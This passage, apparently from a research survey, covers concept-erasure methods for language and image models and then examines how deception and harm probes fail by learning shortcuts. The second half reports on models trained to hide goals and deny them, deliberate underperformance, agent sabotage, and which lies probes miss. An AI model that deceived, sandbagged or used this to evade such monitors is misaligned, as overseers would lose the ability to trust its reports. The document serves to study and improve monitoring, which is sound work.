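| Orthogonal personality directions, Llama | Largest fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points | None on average, but less fluent text |
| Orthogonal personality directions, Mistral | Largest fell from 2.6 to 2.2 points | Fell from 2.4 to 2.3 points |
| COAST instead of the shortest rotation | Benchmark accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.3 percentage points | −0.7 to +2.1 percentage points |
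| Asking for both styles | Corrected by 28.5 percentage points | −13.5 percentage points |
| Steering to correct the other style | Corrected by 19.2 percentage points | −21.9 percentage points |
| Training to imitate corrected answers | Corrected by 26.6 percentage points | −22.1 percentage points |
| Training to prefer corrected answers | Corrected by 29.8 percentage points | −26.9 percentage points |

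## Whether a concept can be erased without its neighbours

Concept erasure can mean removing a concept from a model's representations so that nobody can recover it from them. For example, a hospital might want to remove everything about its patients except the diagnosis before sharing their X-rays as vectors. Erasure can also mean stopping a model from producing a concept, such as a copyrighted cartoon character. A model that never draws the character may still represent it, so each kind of erasure needs its own tests.

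### What a single projection removes

The simplest eraser subtracts the part of h that lies along a concept direction v. If v and a second concept's direction w both have length 1, the part of w that remains has squared length 1 − cos(v, w)². With a cosine of 0.6, the projection removes 36 percent of the squared length of w and leaves a vector of length 0.8. A new probe can still detect the second concept, but the concept's signal is a fifth weaker against the same background noise. With a cosine of 0.1, the projection removes only 1 percent of the squared length. The side effects of steering grow with the cosine itself, so a small overlap matters less for erasure than for steering.

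This projection blocks only probes that read along v. If texts with and without the concept also differ in other directions, a probe can use those instead.

### How LEACE works

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a method that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept.

The guarantee depends on the average vector of the texts that contain the concept, μ₁, and the average vector of those that don't, μ₀. The average score of a linear probe with direction r differs between the two groups by (μ₁ − μ₀) · r, which is zero for every r if the two averages are equal. In that case, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, no linear probe can achieve a lower error than a constant guess on the measures people normally use to train probes.

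Many transformations would make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is

h' = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) whitens the space, P picks out the part along the whitened difference of means, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening. If v is the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, the formula simplifies to

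h' = h − [ v · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (v · Σ⁻¹v) ] v

LEACE subtracts along the difference of means, v, but uses a different direction, Σ⁻¹v, to set how much to subtract, whereas a plain projection uses v for both. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split between steering and detection.

The guarantee holds for the texts that a researcher used to calculate the averages. On new texts the averages may differ slightly.

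### Why correlated concepts lose information

Suppose that half of a set of biographies are about women, and that 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are nurses. A model represents being female and being a nurse along orthogonal directions, and each reading is 1 or 0. On average, women's vectors differ from men's by 1 along the female direction and by 0.6 along the nurse direction. LEACE subtracts half of this difference from every woman's vector and adds half to every man's:

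| Biography | Nurse reading before | Nurse reading after |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 1 | 0.7 |
| Man, nurse | 1 | 1.3 |
| Woman, other job | 0 | −0.3 |
| Man, other job | 0 | 0.3 |

The female reading is now 0.5 for everyone, and the nurse reading averages 0.5 for both women and men. But the gap in nurse reading between female nurses and men in other jobs has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. In real data, where readings are noisy, a probe for nurses would start to confuse these two groups.

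Orthogonal directions didn't prevent the loss, because LEACE's effect depends on how often the concepts occur together as well as on the angle between them. Any linear eraser would cause some loss, because a linear probe that still identified nurses perfectly would give women an average score of 0.8 and men 0.2, so it would also detect gender.

Erasure has also removed less gender information than it seems to have. Among nurses, men now score 1.3 and women 0.7, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can read the person's gender from the vector. A non-linear probe can recover gender without being given the person's job, because each of the four groups has its own value.

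He and colleagues prove that a compromise between these two problems is unavoidable. Suppose that an eraser did hide gender from linear probes both among nurses and among people with other jobs. The average score of any linear probe would then depend only on occupation. Call it m₁ for nurses and m₀ for everyone else. The difference between women's and men's average scores would be

(0.8 − 0.2)(m₁ − m₀)

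Hiding gender in the whole population as well requires this to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. But then no linear probe could detect nurses either. Whenever two concepts are correlated, an eraser that hides one in the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the first readable within groups.

### The words around "nurse"

Word vectors can retain a lot of information about gender outside the direction that researchers erase. Two well-known methods aim to remove gender from words that are not gendered by definition, such as job titles. Both measure a word's bias as the dot product of its vector with the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". One method sets this dot product to zero in finished vectors. The other trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in the last number, which users can drop. By this measure, both methods removed most of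 the bias.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the rest of the vector still carried information about gender. They took the 500 words most biased toward men and the 500 most biased toward women in the original vectors, then sorted the treated vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words with the first method and 85.6 percent with the second, compared with almost 100 percent before treatment. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy for the first method and 97 percent for the second.

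After one component was subtracted from every word's vector, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The subtraction barely changes the distances between words, so words with the same stereotype stay close together. LEACE would do better against linear classifiers, but its guarantee doesn't cover the non-linear classifier in this experiment.

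Some of these neighbours share meaning as well as a stereotype. Nurses and caregivers, for example, both look after people. Moving the two words apart to hide gender would also remove this real similarity, as the overlap view predicts.

### Protecting a chosen concept

Newer methods let a researcher name a correlated concept to protect. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one of them, SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's condition and also requires the covariance between the vectors and the protected concept to stay the same. In the nursing example, which has no spare dimensions, SPLINCE would only stretch the nurse readings further from 0.5, and a newly trained probe would do no better. The proof by He and colleagues also applies to SPLINCE. Because it keeps a linear signal for occupation, it must leave gender readable among people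 with the same occupation.

He and colleagues instead propose leaving some information about gender in place. Their method, TC-LEACE, removes only the average differences between women and men within each occupation. In the example, it would erase the female direction and leave every nurse reading at 1 or 0. Nobody could then use the vector to tell male nurses from female ones, but they could still guess gender from occupation with an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

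One study tested erasure on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image models. After LEACE, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups in all four models. The usual check, a probe trained on the whole population, was a less reliable guide to this leakage the more strongly the attributes were associated.

In a practical example with chest X-rays, the vectors were supposed to show whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for one. After LEACE, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the vectors detected them less well than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. LEACE also made linear probes for the diagnosis less accurate. TC-LEACE restored most of that accuracy, and its leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a margin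 of LEACE's that the researchers had set in advance.

Whether TC-LEACE counts as erasing a concept depends on the purpose. It suits a hospital that has already decided to share the diagnosis, but not an employer who wants a hiring system to ignore gender, because the system could still favour men by favouring the jobs that men tend to have.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Most measurements of how erasure affects what a model produces come from text-to-image diffusion models. Such a model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a prompt. To erase a concept, researchers usually retrain the model so that its prediction of the noise for that concept's prompt matches the original model's prediction for a replacement, often an empty prompt. If ε is the original model's prediction and ε' the edited model's, training minimises

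‖ε'(erased) − ε(replacement)‖² + ‖ε'(neutral) − ε(neutral)‖²

The second term keeps the output for a neutral prompt unchanged. Nothing in the formula protects any other concept.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured the resulting damage in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings, and equipment such as cassette players. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of each of the 25, and used an image classifier to check whether the right concept was among its five best guesses. The damage to concept j from erasing concept i is

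damage(i → j) = detection rate of j before erasing i − detection rate of j after

The result is a matrix much like the one Ong and colleagues made for steering, with a row for each erased concept and a column for each concept tested.

Erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, reduced its detection rate to zero and substantially damaged the other four breeds, but left nearly all the other concepts intact. As with steering, erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

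Erasing any of the concepts tested, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh, damaged the model's ability to generate an oboe or a bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells. The original model had produced these two recognisably in only about 60 to 80 percent of images, compared with nearly 100 percent for most of the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

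Fragility could also explain some of the asymmetry. Suppose that erasing either the saxophone or the oboe disturbs the other by the same amount. If the model draws saxophones well but its oboes are barely recognisable to begin with, the saxophones would still be recognisable after the disturbance, and only the oboe's detection rate would fall. The matrix would then be asymmetric even though the two concepts affect each other equally.

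The local damage is evidence against crowding as the main cause, because crowding should mostly link unrelated concepts. But it doesn't show that the damage follows meaning, because Bui and colleagues chose the neighbours by which concepts the classifier confused with the first one in each group. For 500 generated images of English springers, the classifier's top ten predictions included the Clumber spaniel 315 times and the border collie 39 times. The neighbours were therefore concepts that looked alike, and the experiment had no pairs that are associated but look different, such as "stork" and "baby".

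### Which replacement does least harm

Bui and colleagues then erased one concept from each group, testing seven replacements for it. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the concept least effectively. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best compromise in all five groups was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

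Their explanation is that replacing a concept with a close relative requires a smaller change to the model's weights. Hinton and colleagues' division of an ape's pattern into common and specific parts helps to show why. If a springer's representation has one part for dogs and another for the breed, turning springers into spaniels changes mainly the second part. Turning them into nothing in particular also means cancelling the first part, which the representations of other breeds also use. Replacing "garbage truck" with a synonym such as "waste collection vehicle" requires almost no change, so the model still draws garbage trucks.

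By this reasoning, "dog" should also be a good replacement for "English springer", but using it still damaged the other breeds. Perhaps the model's typical dog looks less like an English springer than a Clumber spaniel does.

Choosing replacements by hand takes time, so a method called AGE searches a list of candidate words for one that the erasure would disturb a lot but whose images still differ from those of the erased concept. This is usually a closely related concept. Training then protects the replacement's images.

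In the hardest test, they erased all 25 concepts at once and checked 25 similar concepts and 50 unrelated ones. The similar concepts included wolves and Chihuahuas for the erased dogs, and cellos and guitars for the erased instruments. The table gives average detection rates. ESD and UCE are two earlier methods.

| | Erased concepts | Similar concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97% | 98% | 96% |
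| ESD | 22% | 61% | 78% |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AGE, candidates from 3,000 common words | 20% | 66% | 78% |
| AGE, candidates chosen by hand | 31% | 91% | 92% |

UCE erased everything, including the concepts it was meant to keep. AGE with hand-picked candidates preserved the neighbours best but also left more of the erased concepts intact. The classifier still recognised the erased buildings in 75 percent of images, compared with 91 percent before erasure. Erasing so many concepts at once also did more damage to unrelated concepts, with ESD reducing their detection by 18 percentage points.

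### From cups to wine glasses

Saha, Saha and colleagues tested erasure with more detailed prompts in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025). They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and used four other models to check what the images showed.

Four methods of erasing "cup" reduced the detection rate for cups from about 92 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. They also reduced the rate for wine glasses, which they should have preserved, from 91 percent to between 41 and 48 percent. A wine glass is similar to a cup in shape and use, and people often see the two together, so we can't tell from this pair whether similarity or association caused the drop.

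Across all the erasures, concepts closer to the erased one suffered more, as Bui and colleagues had found, but the damage spread much further than in their results. With six erasure methods, detection of everything that should have been kept fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 68 percent, even though most of the prompts used to test this had little to do with the erased concept. For example, after the researchers erased "green broccoli", the model could no longer draw a green handbag. Bui and colleagues used prompts that named only an object, so their tests might have missed damage to the way the model combines objects with colours or sizes.

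After an object was erased, some of the properties a prompt gave it moved to another object. For example, when a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with benches erased could produce a wooden bird. The second object took on a property meant for the first in about 35 percent of images from the original model, and in 52 to 62 percent after erasure. The model still processed the word "wooden", but with no bench in the image, its attention to that word shifted to the bird. This can happen even if the model doesn't associate benches with birds, since the two only need to appear in the same prompt.

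### Sparing a list of kept concepts

In July 2026, Upman, Jain and Gowda, in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), proposed a method that leaves the weights alone and edits the model's activity while it draws. Their method, CARE, works on the vectors that carry information from the words of the prompt to the image. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the target's direction t. CARE first adjusts that direction, using the vectors of a few concepts that it should keep:

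d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

The M rows of B are the vectors of the kept concepts, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how much protection those concepts get. The formula shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts share. It resembles whitening, except that the variation comes only from the kept concepts. Like AdaVD, CARE barely changes a word whose vector has a low cosine with t.

The earlier directions for bread and butter, with a cosine of 0.5, show the effect. Suppose that a researcher erases bread and keeps butter, and applies the subtraction in full:

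| γ | Bread reading left in a text about bread | Butter reading left in a text about butter |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (the plain projection) | 0% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 96% |
| Close to 0 | 25% | 100% |

Leaving butter untouched means leaving a quarter of the bread reading, because that quarter is the part the two concepts share.

Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with γ at 0.5. They measured erasure by how well the images matched the name of the erased character (lower is better), and damage by how far images of other concepts moved from the original model's (again, lower is better):

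| | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, match after erasure (28.5 before) | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| Change in Mickey Mouse | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Change in SpongeBob | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Change in Pikachu | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Change in dogs | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Change in legislators | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Here CARE erased Snoopy more thoroughly and did less damage. Some older methods that retrain the model did far more damage, and one, MACE, changed images of Mickey Mouse by 118. Both AdaVD and CARE changed images of legislators more than images of Mickey Mouse, so the damage did not depend only on resemblance to Snoopy.

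The benefit was smaller when the researchers erased several characters together. With Snoopy and Mickey Mouse as joint targets, CARE lowered Mickey's match only from 26.6 to 22.6, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.9, though CARE again did less damage to the other concepts. CARE also protects concepts only through the list it is given, so it would not protect a neighbour that shares nothing with that list.

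### Routes through associates

A narrow eraser leaves neighbouring concepts intact, but a user may be able to reach the erased concept through them. Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then asked for cars, buses and similar objects. Between 92 and 95 percent of the images still showed a vehicle, compared with 96 percent before the erasure. Kitchen objects were harder to recover this way, at 59 to 66 percent, down from 95 percent.

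A prompt can also bring back an erased concept through an associated one. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that no longer draws Tom Cruise when a prompt names him but does when the prompt asks for a still from *Mission Impossible*. The actor and the film share few properties, but they appear together in many captions. Testing with only the actor's name would make the erasure look successful.

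Liu and colleagues widened the erasure to cover such prompts. Their method adds small random changes to the vector for the erased concept, then trains the model to treat the resulting vectors like the replacement. This alone damaged unrelated concepts, so they also trained the model to keep its output unchanged for vectors sampled further away. The radius of the random changes determines which neighbours are treated as part of the concept. But nearby vectors in the space of prompts do not necessarily represent associates. If the vector for *Mission Impossible* lies far from the one for Tom Cruise, a radius wide enough to include it would also include many other actors.

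Han, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, choose the neighbours with a procedure much like the spreading activation of Collins and Loftus. They link words whose vectors have a high cosine similarity, start with a score on the word to erase, and let it spread along the links:

s = exp(−φL)y

Here y is 1 for the erased word and 0 for the others, the matrix L describes the links, and φ controls how far the score spreads. The score can reach words at most two links away. The method then takes the eight highest-scoring words, such as "grizzly" and "panda" for "bear", and deletes from the prompt any word too closely tied to them.

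The links are based on cosines, so they measure similarity more directly than association. Because the number of neighbours is fixed, erasing a concept with three close relatives may also remove several others that it hardly resembles, while a concept with twenty can still be reached through the rest. The method edits only the prompt, so the model can still draw a bear if a description gets past the filter.

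The compromise is harder to avoid when an associated concept has legitimate uses. Someone who wants to block every picture of Tom Cruise could remove *Mission Impossible*, but this would also block pictures of its other actors. An eraser can remove Cruise and leave the film only if the model represents the two separately enough.

A similar problem arises when researchers try to make a language model unlearn a topic. Knowing how a virus spreads, for example, can help people design vaccines as well as cause harm. But the image results are only a rough guide to how far the damage would spread in a language model. A picture either shows a cup or doesn't, whereas a language model that has lost one fact might still infer it from others. To measure the damage, researchers would need to test the model on the erased topic, closely related topics and unrelated ones, and include indirect questions whose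 answers depend on the erased facts.

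## Whether a detector can tell deception or harm from what usually accompanies it

A probe does not change the model, so spillover in detection produces wrong readings. The probe responds to a related concept, or it misses its own concept when the related one is absent. Developers hope to use probes to monitor deployed models for deception and harm, where such an error could mean missing a lie or wrongly blocking a customer.

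### How a probe learns a shortcut

Developers train language models to be honest and to follow instructions, so in most datasets a lie is also an answer that the model should not give and rarely would. A probe trained on such data can separate lies from honest answers by detecting any of these three properties.

Suppose that a model represents falsehood and disobedience along orthogonal directions, and that disobedience has the stronger signal. In the training examples, every lie reads 1 for falsehood and 3 for disobedience, and every honest answer reads 0 for both. The difference of means is then (1, 3). A probe along this direction gives every lie a score of 10 and every honest answer a score of 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. It fails as soon as the two properties come apart:

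| Answer | Falsehood | Disobedience | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobedient lie (in training) | 1 | 3 | 10 | Lie |
| Obedient honest answer (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest |
| Obedient lie | 1 | 0 | 1 | Honest |
| Disobedient honest answer | 0 | 3 | 9 | Lie |

A probe that measured only falsehood, only disobedience, or any mixture of the two with positive weights would also have separated the training examples, and nothing in those examples favours the right one. On a test set of only obedient lies and disobedient honest answers, the probe in the table would rank every honest answer above every lie. Its AUROC would be 0, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The same fault put maleness into the steering direction for French.

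### Telling a shortcut from overlap inside the model

In this example, the model represents the two concepts separately, but the probe confuses them. A probe could also fail because the model represents lying and disobedience so similarly at that layer that no linear probe can separate them. To tell which is happening, a researcher can train a new probe on activity from the same layer, using examples in which the two properties vary independently. If the new probe works, the old one had learned a shortcut. If it fails too, the model probably doesn't separate the concepts at that layer, at least not in a way a linear probe can detect.

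Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-play in which characters had reasons to deceive, then applied it to two sets of answers about insider trading and one in which the model deliberately underperformed. It scored 0.71 and 0.87 on insider trading and 0.61 on underperformance. New probes trained on each target set scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, even when restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-play activity varied most. Those directions therefore held the information needed to detect deception in the target sets, but the original probe had weighted them badly.

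Yoo and Skapars then searched the 100 directions for a subset that would let a probe trained only on role-play transfer. Between 8 and 15 directions were enough to raise the score for underperformance from 0.61 to 0.83. The search used labelled answers from the target sets, which a real monitor wouldn't have. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the underperformance score rose only to 0.66, but the score on the harder insider-trading set rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

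A new probe can learn a new shortcut. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several kinds of probe on four sets of lies that the probes had not been trained on, and the average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. Probes trained and tested within each set averaged 0.93. Part of that 0.93 may come from quirks of each set that accompany lying. A high score on more examples of the same kind can't rule this out, so the test needs examples in which those quirks and lying don't go together.

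### Honest answers that trigger deception probes

One way to separate deception from what usually accompanies it is to remove the deception and keep the rest. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. One probe was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. In the new tests, the model said false things openly, as a joke or a game, or repeated someone else's lie because its task required it. All of these answers counted as honest, so whenever a probe flagged deception, it was a false positive.

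Both probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 percent of answers when the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or recited an actor's line. They wrongly flagged less than 36 percent when it translated or paraphrased a character's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96 percent of its answers and the other probe flagged 4 percent.

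Some of these alarms would be correct if the probes were meant to detect falsehoods rather than the intent to deceive, because a sarcastic answer is false. The low rates for translation and paraphrase may also understate the probe's response to the lie. Gupta and colleagues averaged its score over the whole answer, which often included the model's comment about its translation or paraphrase, and this ordinary text could have lowered the average.

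### Setting truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

A more precise test takes one feature that usually accompanies lying and reverses its relation to truth. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for three such features in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered sometimes as an ordinary assistant and sometimes as a character who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer.

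In the role-play data, the honest answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction to play a character. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction. For example, an instruction to play a flat-earther might precede the statement that the Earth is round.

The other three sets separate truth from one companion at a time:

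- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains worked examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the wrong answer to the next question becomes the likelier one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

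The table gives AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for the researchers' new probe and six of the eight earlier ones. A score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly all the answers the wrong way round.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
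| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| One question, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

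On this model, all eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three sets. Seven scored below 0.4 on compliance, as one would expect if they had learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. The exception, a probe trained on a single question, got the persona-belief set entirely wrong. Its developers had reversed its direction because it worked better that way.

The new probe was trained on statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. Some of its training examples were yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In those examples, the true answer was unlikely and giving it meant disobeying the instruction, so a probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would have misclassified them. It is therefore unsurprising that the new probe passed the tests for obedience and likelihood. Its score of 0.98 on role-play with the same prompt is better evidence,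 because its training data included no role-played characters. It scored at least 0.90 on role-play in all three models.

A probe that passes the three tests can still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.17 on role-play with the same prompt. It must have responded to something else that usually accompanies truth, but von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

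Von Klinski and colleagues also disagree with Gupta and colleagues about what a detector should flag. They count a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when a user has asked it to play a character who believes the statement. Gupta and colleagues count such role-play as honest. A probe that flags a medieval physician's mistaken theory would pass von Klinski and colleagues' test, but it would fail Gupta and colleagues' test if it also flagged the medieval peasant. Better training can't resolve this disagreement, because the two groups want to detect different things.

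### Lies that look like obedience

Compliance may also explain a puzzling result from Moustafa and colleagues. One of their test sets used questions about whether a model knew how to perform a dangerous task. The model lied when it denied knowledge it had shown elsewhere. Most transferred probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually rated the honest admission as more deceptive than the lie.

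Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. But developers train models not to help with dangerous tasks, so the denial is also the more obedient answer. A probe that treats disobedience as deception would make the same mistake even if the model represented both kinds of falsehood alike. The training examples came from DolusChat, the dataset also used for the earlier probe that scored 0.03 on compliance. The two studies used different models, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

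Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on the cleaner features from a sparse autoencoder did no better overall than probes on the ordinary activity of Gemma 2 27B. On the denials of dangerous knowledge, for example, the standard linear probe scored 0.35 on ordinary activity and 0.31 on the features. This result isn't strong evidence that the concepts of lying and disobedience overlap. Even if the model has a separate feature for each, a probe can rely on the wrong one when the training examples always contain both.

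An instruction to lie also often accompanies lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROC scores of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models, but most of the lies came from prompts that told the model to deceive. At the threshold used in practice, the detectors flagged only 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger one's. The overall scores hid this failure because the instructed lies were far more numerous.

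### Matching the probe to the lie

If different kinds of lie are usually accompanied by different things, training a separate probe for each might help. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained the probes on factual statements preceded by either an honest or a dishonest instruction. They wrote versions of the instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of answers.

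A probe with a generic pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average by 0.032, and choosing the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how all of them performed on that dataset.

Two checks suggest that some of the gain is real. When the researchers picked the best of the 16 probes on half of a set, the same probe was also best on the other half in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance. They also generated a new set for each type of deception, and the probe designed for that type beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only eight. Many of the probes gave similar scores to the same answers, so they were probably not detecting 16 separate kinds of deception.

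The choice of instructions explained 71 percent of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained less than 3 percent. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But the examples differed only in their instructions, and the researchers cut the end of each statement, which would have shown whether it was true. A probe could therefore do well in training by detecting the instruction to be dishonest.

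One example supports this more cautious reading. The model played a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company even if that meant leaving things out, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about faulty software before two crashes. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would again mean mistaking disobedience for deception.

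### Breaking the associations with varied examples

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that one probe can work across many situations. It uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of false and honest final answers, and controls for transcript length and number of messages.

Most of the examples are hard to classify using shortcuts. The researchers often took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest after an accurate answer and a lie after an inaccurate one, and "No" is the reverse. Neither the reply nor the accuracy of the earlier answer predicts the label on its own, and no weighted sum of the two separates the classes. A linear probe can succeed only if the model also represents whether the reply correctly describes the earlier answer.

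A particularly demanding test used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The researchers removed the reasoning that came before the denial, so nothing in the text distinguished the honest model from the lying one. Their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

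The text can't account for this result, but a general difference between the two models might. A second test avoids that problem by comparing each model's false denials of goals it had with its true denials of goals it did not have. The probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two more. It scored only 0.63 on the eighth, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. That score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model may not have represented itself as having the goal before.

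A much simpler method did about as well on these eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This method's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Probes had a clearer advantage when the researchers monitored agents for sabotage. The best probes detected more harmful steps than other models that read the agents' actions.

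These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe can detect only what usually accompanies lying. They also suggest why mixing kinds of lie did not help Moustafa and colleagues. Their fabrications, omissions and exaggerations all came from DolusChat, so what accompanied the lies may have stayed the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the situations. On the sabotage task, their probes were still improving when they had used all the training data.

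However, Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect only knowing falsehoods, rather than all deception. They define these as statements that the model believes to be false, and infer belief from evidence such as a contradictory tool result earlier in the conversation, or the answer the model gives when it has no incentive to lie. They don't try to detect intent, or true statements chosen to mislead, such as an accurate list of the files an agent repaired that leaves out the ones it deleted.

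Developers may also struggle to collect enough examples of the behaviour they most want to catch, because it is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that many ordinary examples can partly make up for this. When they had at most ten dishonest answers, training with 340 honest answers, rather than only as many as there were dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.055 on average.

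They also had a language model write extra examples of spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. The probes seem to have learned the style of the artificial examples, which is another shortcut.

### Harmful requests and legitimate work on the same topic

Violent words and dangerous topics often accompany harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish harm from both. For each of five models, Schwarz trained a probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then set the threshold to catch about 95 percent of another 100 harmful requests.

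Alarming words alone rarely triggered the probes. They flagged at most 1.2 percent of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test that includes questions such as how to kill a computer process. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. The probes flagged 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, but also 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones.

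The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83 to 93 percent of pairs. This did not provide a usable threshold, because scores also differed between topics. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about fraud score 6 and 5. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about fraud also blocks the legitimate request about malware.

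Detectors trained in other ways on the same broad examples made the opposite error. They flagged at most 21 percent of the legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones. Both rates have to be considered together, because false alarms can easily be reduced by letting more harmful requests through.

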